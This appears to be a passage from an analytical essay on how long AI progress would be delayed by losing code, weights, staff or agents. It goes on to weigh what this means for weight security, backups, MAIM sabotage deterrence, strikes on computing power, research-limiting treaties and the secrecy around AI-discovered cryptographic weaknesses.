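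**A lost code archive.** Programmers with AI agents can rewrite code much faster than their predecessors wrote it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each produced eight times as much code a day as they used to, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If a company's code took three years to write by hand, and agents make the work three to eight times as fast, rewriting it all would take four and a half months to a year. The staff could probably halve that time, because they know the design and can leave out code they no longer use.

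If the weights survive, the staff can check part of the new code by using it to run the old model and comparing the answers with saved ones. The code for training the next model is harder to check, particularly if the logs of earlier runs were lost in the same archive. The company would first have to get its agents running again or rent another company's.

Suppose half of an AI company's researchers resign and the company keeps its chips. In the model Tadepalli uses, research continues at 68 per cent of its old speed. If replacements steadily restore the old speed over a year, the company ends up about two months behind. If they take two years, it ends up about four months behind. If the speed never recovers, a milestone that was a year away arrives five and a half months late.

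The model treats all researchers as interchangeable, so it leaves out anything that only the departed researchers could do. This omission is the main reason to extend the range to a year. Meta's hiring in 2025 had no clear result after nine months, which suggests that money can't quickly replace such people. But researchers who resign usually keep doing research. The people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic added a competitor, so a resignation that sets one company back by months may not delay worldwide progress at all, and might even speed it up.

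A company that loses a model's weights can restore them within days if it has a usable backup. Without one, a company that still knows its method mainly has to repeat the final training run. If that run took three months and the later training and testing took one or two, the company needs four or five months to replace the model. If better chips and methods have since tripled what it gets out of a day of training, the three-month run takes only one month. Few companies would want an exact copy of an old model, and one that was about to train its successor might hardly fall behind in research, although its customers would notice the loss.

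**One company closing.** The low end of the range assumes that the company had a one-month lead and that rivals quickly hire its staff and buy its chips. The high end comes from the earlier example, in which the company had a two-month lead and the world permanently lost a quarter of its research effort. A follower that had depended heavily on the leader would be delayed longer, but this would slow progress worldwide only if no stronger rival remained.

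**All private knowledge gone.** In this scenario, every AI company loses its unpublished code, data, weights and records, and every researcher forgets whatever was never published. No fire or resignation could cause this, but it is a useful high-end case because it shows how much knowledge the public literature would preserve. People could still use open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones, so the AI available to the world would not be much worse at first.

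Improving on those models would be harder. Their developers keep their data and much of their training code private, and would have lost them too. If private methods were worth a factor of three to ten, the first formula gives a delay of six months to a year. Finding ten lost results in parallel takes nine to fifteen months, depending on whether one of them is especially hard. The range extends to two years because researchers would also have to relearn how to keep very large training runs going. Anthropic's founders needed about two years to catch up, even though they remembered how to train GPT-3. Everyone would still know that frontier models were possible and roughly how much computing they took, which should keep the delay well below the time the original work took.

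### When AI does much of the research

These estimates depend on how fast research is moving. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing roughly twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index have been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

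The estimate was about 1.7 before it included Anthropic's latest internal models (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026), so data from public releases alone would probably understate the change. But the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Other evidence suggests the acceleration is not confined to one company. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April and attributed it to reasoning models.

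It is less clear how much of the speed-up comes from AI agents. METR's tentative figure was 80 per cent, and Lorica notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for experiments, and that allowing for this brings the share due to AI below half. If the share is half rather than 80 per cent, a company that loses its agents keeps 75 per cent of its speed instead of 60 per cent, and a milestone a year away arrives four months late instead of eight.

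When research speeds up, each month of delay leaves a company further behind. Suppose effective compute used to grow tenfold a year and now grows twice as fast, or tenfold every six months. A six-month delay used to leave a company behind by a factor of about three, and it now leaves it behind by a factor of ten. But losing any particular method delays the company by half as many months as before, because the company regains the same factor in half the time.

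The delay can get shorter while the amount of progress lost grows. This happens when rebuilding speeds up, but by less than research in general does, so the company falls further behind. If rebuilding speeds up by more than research in general, a loss does less damage than it used to.

A pilot experiment gives some evidence of how fast rebuilding could become. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 to make a training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A well-defined task like this is more like rewriting a lost program than working out why a former colleague distrusted a promising result.

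Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers a much larger gain in labour from METR's estimate. Effective compute grows through better methods and more computing power. If each used to supply half of the growth, and overall progress has doubled without faster growth in computing power, methods must be improving three times as fast as before. But finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, tripling the speed by adding labour alone requires nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the gain at four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now, because researchers have already found the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted evidence, and the result depends heavily on the assumed equation.

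Experiments take time to run, so even a tenfold gain in labour would speed up rebuilding by less than ten times. Suppose rebuilding used to take 12 months, with eight months of people's work and four of waiting for experiments. If labour becomes ten times as fast and experiments get no faster, rebuilding takes 4.8 months. If research elsewhere is also moving at twice its old pace, the company loses 9.6 months of progress, measured at the old pace, compared with 12 before. But if the original 12 months included only four months of work and eight of waiting, rebuilding takes 8.4 months and the company loses almost 17 months of progress.

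Which example is closer depends on what the company has lost. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies. They imagined replacing each employee at their company with 30 copies who thought 30 times as fast, which would give the company 900 times as much labour. They guessed that progress would be only two to 20 times as fast, and most named the time needed to run experiments as the main limit. One said experiments were already queuing for chips.

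The researchers expected small experiments to speed up more than large ones, since most of the work in a small experiment is coding. A company could therefore soon recover a method whose benefit shows up in a small test, but recovering one that helps only at large scale would still require large, slow runs.

METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this finding. Davidson (2026) reasons in *Updates from METR report* that progress could not have doubled if a shortage of computing power for experiments were already a severe limit, but that the shortage could still become one later. A company trying to recover dozens of lost results at once would need to run unusually many experiments in a short time, so it might reach that limit before companies that had lost nothing.

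The estimate changes most if the company loses the agents themselves. Suppose rebuilding then takes the full 12 months, while rivals keep their agents and continue at double speed. In that time, the rivals would make as much progress as used to take two years.

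## What this means for security, sabotage and treaties

An intruder who copies an AI model helps whoever receives the copy catch up, but doesn't delay the owner, who still has the original. An intruder who deletes the model delays the owner only if no backup, record or employee holds the same knowledge, and delays the world only if no rival has it either.

A theft can protect the world against a later loss. If a company's only data centre burned down a month after a spy had copied its best model, the model would survive in the spy's country. The company might need months to replace it, but the fire would cause little or no delay to technical progress worldwide.

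### Guarding the weights or the methods

Someone who steals a model's weights and has enough chips can use the model almost at once, but the advantage doesn't last. A rival four months behind would have had an equally good model four months later anyway. A stolen training method can be useful for longer, because the thief keeps the gain in every later model until they would have found the method themselves. By the earlier formula, the gain from a method that triples efficiency equals nearly six months of progress when effective compute grows tenfold a year.

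That seems to make methods more important to guard than weights, but methods are also much harder to guard. An employee can carry a method to a new job in her head. The weights of a frontier model are too large to memorise, and a company can limit which machines hold them and watch for unusually large transfers. Guarding a method also gains very little if rivals find it by themselves, as at least two companies did with the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them.

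The likely thief also matters. A criminal group could do a lot of harm with stolen weights but could not use a training method, because it has no large cluster. A rich rival government could use both. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model now if it wanted to, and that such theft might keep China competitive even if its own AI industry fell behind.

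Guarding model weights matters more as AI agents do more of the research. A thief can then use the stolen model to do research, which could speed up work on the next model. The gain would be smaller for a thief that already had good agents, and anyone can download models that are only a few months behind the best.

### Backups, colleagues and leaks

Some precautions against losing knowledge are cheap. A company can keep its weights, code, data and experiment logs in at least two places that no single fire, mistake or employee could destroy together. The Kyoto files disappeared because of an error during a backup, so a second copy gives little protection if the same faulty program can overwrite it. Staff also need to practise restoring the copies, since a backup that nobody has tested may not work.

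Protecting what people know takes more of their time. At least two people should be able to run each important system, and they will learn how only by taking turns. Researchers should write down their failed experiments, including whether they blamed the idea or suspected a bug. A company could test its records by asking a team to rebuild a small model from them without talking to the people who wrote them. Every question the team wanted to ask would reveal a gap, which the writers could fill while they were still at the company. This test would find missing information, but it would not pass on the kind of judgement that the Glasgow physicists learned only by working beside a colleague from Moscow.

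All these precautions conflict with secrecy, because each extra copy could be stolen and each extra person who is informed might talk. Suppose each copy of a model has a 5 per cent chance of being destroyed in a year and a 2 per cent chance of leaking, and that these risks are independent.

| Copies | Chance of losing them all | Chance that at least one leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 4% |
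| 3 | 0.01% | 5.9% |

The second copy removes nearly all the risk of loss, so a third mostly adds a risk of theft. But if one administrator can delete every copy, the risks of loss are not independent, and the extra copies add much less safety than the table shows.

A company can make its backup harder to steal by encrypting it and storing the key elsewhere, because a thief then has to steal both. The company can also split the key among five people so that any three of them together can restore the backup. No single person can then leak the key, and the company can still restore the backup if it loses two of the five.

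There is no equivalent for knowledge in people's heads. A company can tell three or four people about each method and let only a few know all of them, which would protect it against one resignation. This would help much less if a whole team left, and few people would understand how the parts fit together. The Soviet biological weapons programme took this kind of secrecy so far that its scientists could not ask their neighbours for help.

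Companies and governments may also disagree about how many copies of a company's work to keep. If one company loses its work, its rivals can probably limit the worldwide delay to a few months, so most of the damage falls on the company. If its model weights leak, nobody can recall them, and the damage may fall on everyone else. A government worried about misuse might therefore prefer fewer copies than the company's shareholders would.

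### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, proposed with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that the threat of sabotage could keep countries from racing to build superintelligence. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important area. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that governments would fear for their survival if a rival were about to build one alone, and would sabotage the rival's project, first covertly and then, if that failed, with open attacks. Since every government could foresee this, each would hold back. The three call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

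AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out, however, that nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, while MAIM relies on sabotage before the rival succeeds. A country can deter a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate, even if retaliation would not undo the damage. Sabotage has to stop the project or delay it long enough to matter, so whether MAIM works depends on how quickly an AI project can recover.

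The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, doubts that MAIM would be stable. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), any deterrent needs a red line that both sides can see and that the other side must cross to do what the deterrent is meant to prevent. It also needs a believable threat of harm severe enough to outweigh what the other side hopes to gain.

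Hendrycks has suggested treating thousands of AIs doing AI research without human help as a red line. He expects this to take months to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice and interfere. MIRI answers that it might happen too fast for that, and that companies automate research in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. METR's study of Anthropic supports the second objection. Its estimates of the speed-up varied widely even though METR had access to internal data, and a foreign government relying on spies would know much less.

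Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also hope the threat of sabotage would let governments demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a government that can't see whether a rival has crossed the line needs the inspections before it can make the threat.

MIRI's other main objection is that sabotage would only delay a project. Developers watch a training run closely, so if someone interfered with it, they could go back to an earlier saved version and lose only the work since then. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. These were only a few games, and the players had to guess how well sabotage would work. But a year's delay may not deter a government that believes superintelligence would give it lasting dominance. MIRI accepts that cautious leaders might give up a project that seemed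 likely to fail, even if the possible gain was enormous.

Wildeford and Delaney add that a government might be too afraid to carry out its threat. America's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might decide that falling behind in AI was less dangerous than attacking. Most people regard a missile attack as an act of war but training an AI model as ordinary business, and MAIM would require governments to start treating some training runs as acts of war too.

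Two readers defended MAIM in comments below the article. One argued that governments could agree on red lines through diplomacy and revise them as the technology changed. The other conceded that nuclear deterrence is much more stable, but thought countries could agree to keep their AI projects vulnerable, for example by putting their computing power in a few large sites. That would work only if a government was willing to make its most valuable project easy to attack, which seems unlikely without a treaty.

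The second reader also counted stealing a rival's weights as sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft could give a government that fears domination much of what it wants without destroying anything. But it would not help a government that fears humans will lose control of the AI, because two countries would then be running the dangerous model.

### What strikes on computing power would achieve

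A model published in 2026 gives rough estimates of the delay caused by the most extreme kind of sabotage, military attacks on a country's AI computing power. Delay here means the extra time the country's effective compute takes to reach a given level because of an attack. In the model, extensive attacks caused delays of roughly one to five years, but no more than three years when they came in the last year before superintelligence.

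The delay is short because most of the computing power a fast-growing country will have in two years does not exist yet. Suppose the total triples every year, from one unit to three and then to nine. An attack destroys nine tenths of the first unit, but new chips keep arriving on schedule. After a year, the country has 2.1 units instead of three, which puts it about four months behind. After two years, it has 8.1 instead of nine and is about a month behind, not counting the research it missed. In the 2026 model, the longer delays came from attacks that also blocked new computing power.

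A government can also pool the computing power that survives an attack. Suppose the leading company has a quarter of the country's computing power and an attack destroys half of the total. If the government gives the company nine tenths of what remains, as the author assumed, the company will have 45 per cent of the original total, nearly twice as much as before. A limited attack could therefore speed up the project it was meant to stop.

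Attacks on computing power don't erase past progress in methods. Engineers would still know which experiments had worked and could continue smaller ones on the surviving chips. That knowledge would have been expensive to acquire, since experiments cost far more than final training runs.

The model assumes that the attacked country keeps building as fast as it had planned. But investors might refuse to pay for new data centres that an enemy could destroy, which would lengthen the delay unless the government paid instead. The estimates also rely on forecasts in which AI greatly speeds up research. If methods improved more slowly, the country would depend more on the lost chips and would probably take longer to recover.

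The author doubted that the extra time would be worth much. An attacked government would probably hide its research, put the military in charge and trust its rivals less, which would make safety work and negotiation harder. After Fakhrizadeh was killed, Iran's parliament voted to expand uranium enrichment. The earliest attacks would cause the longest delays, but governments would have the least evidence of danger at that stage.

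### Why campaigners reject violence

The best-known groups campaigning for a halt to AI reject violence against researchers. PauseAI wants an international treaty and holds peaceful protests. Stop AI's members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices but commit to non-violence. Campaigners argue that attacking people is wrong whatever they are building, and that it would turn the public against a cause that needs governments to act.

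The evidence on lost scientists also suggests that violence would be very unlikely to delay AI worldwide by much, because other researchers and rival companies would continue the work. Violence could make companies more secretive, which would make a treaty harder to verify.

Some campaigners accept governments using force to enforce a treaty. MIRI recounts that its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called in 2023 for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was proposing action by states under an agreement, and the target was a building. Critics can object that people work in data centres and that such a strike could start a war.

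### Treaties that limit research or publication

MIRI would prefer governments to set the limit much earlier than automated research, at making advanced chips or at gathering enough of them to train a frontier model. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a research team has become too productive.

But a limit on computing power weakens as methods improve. Suppose a treaty caps training runs at a tenth of what a dangerous model would need today. If better methods triple efficiency every year, developers can build that model under the cap after

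ln(10) / ln(3) = 2.1 years.

If the treaty also slows research, so that efficiency grows by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the cap lasts 5.7 years. This is the main argument for restricting research as well as chips. The cap alone would slow some research, because some methods show their value only in large experiments. But it would do little to stop people from finding methods that work at small scale, and inspectors could hardly search every laptop for them.

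Limits on publication alone would do less. They would lengthen the follower lag, since rivals would have to rediscover each method, but the leader would keep advancing. Leading companies already keep their most valuable methods to themselves, so the limits would mostly affect universities and the developers of open-weight models. The limits could also slow AI safety research unless the treaty exempted it. A treaty could not withdraw papers and weights that people have already downloaded.

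A treaty could instead try to let the knowledge fade, as MacKenzie and Spinardi imagined for nuclear weapons. Ritchie places forms of disarmament on a spectrum according to how hard it would be to rearm. At one end, a country takes its bombs apart but keeps the components and factories. At the other, it gives up the whole industry, perhaps including civilian reactors. He accepts that any state determined to rearm, whatever the time and cost, could probably do so. The realistic aim is therefore "adequate" irreversibility, which makes rearming slow and difficult.

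An adequate AI treaty would make restarting take longer than other countries need to notice and respond. If a country needed a year to resume frontier training and inspectors would notice within three months, the others would have nine months to act. If it had only switched off its chips and kept its code, weights and staff, it could restart within weeks. Ritchie, who borrows the term from research on abandoned technologies, would call that "weak" decline, because everything needed to reverse it is still in place. In "strong" decline, the materials are gone, people have lost their skills, and the links between them are very hard to restore.

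The American nuclear weapons industry began to decline in the 1990s, though no treaty required it. Senior officials lost interest after the Cold War, nuclear careers in the armed forces became less attractive, and the laboratories lost expertise. The government noticed and acted to stop the decline. A treaty that relies on fading knowledge therefore has to keep governments from wanting the knowledge back. Ritchie considers social stigma the most durable protection, citing how hard it would now be for a country like Britain to make slavery or chemical warfare legitimate again.

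Strong decline would be harder to achieve in AI than in nuclear weapons. Weapons designers retire and die, but a stored copy of a capable model keeps what it learned in training. If one country secretly kept such a model, AI agents running on it could explain old code to a new generation of engineers and help them train a successor. But if everyone with experience making advanced chips and keeping thousands of them running together had retired, the engineers would still have to relearn those skills.

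### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to keep secret the weaknesses that their models found in widely used cryptography. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They consulted the American government about what to disclose and when.

The secrecy needs to last only until users have moved to newer standards that the findings do not affect. The two companies plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, and critical systems earlier, but the rest of the internet may take much longer. If the rest of the world had a 10 per cent chance per year of finding the weaknesses, the chance of someone finding them within seven months would be about 6 per cent. At 75 per cent a year, the rate implied by Cottier's estimate for GPT-3, it would be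 about 55 per cent. Nobody outside the companies can tell which figure is closer, because the companies are also withholding the dates that would show how far apart the two discoveries were.

The announcement itself may have raised the rate. Anyone who reads it learns that the weaknesses exist and that an AI model can find them. Similarly, proof that atomic bombs were possible persuaded several governments to build them. But without an announcement, organisations would have had less reason to hurry.

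In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Waiting also did harm in this case, because ten days of rumours made the danger look much worse than it was. Knodel stresses that a mathematical breakthrough does not necessarily break the encryption people use.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts that companies should be careful about what they disclose but objects to slowing the research. She writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that no one can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI companies, and that decades of open attempts to break cryptography have made it strong. She discloses in the article that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI, which cite her argument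 in their statement, also have a commercial interest in continuing the research.

Her objection responds to a dispute over whether the National Security Agency is slowing AI. News reports said that the agency had asked the companies to pause their code-breaking research. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likened the situation to "a secret regulatory regime". The agency disputes the reports and says it isn't slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

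Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports Goldwasser, since a pause at one would not have stopped the other. A pause at both might still have delayed the discoveries by months, if nobody else was close. But the weaknesses already existed, and a pause would also have delayed the warning. If a hostile government had found them first and said nothing, nobody else would have known they needed to hurry.
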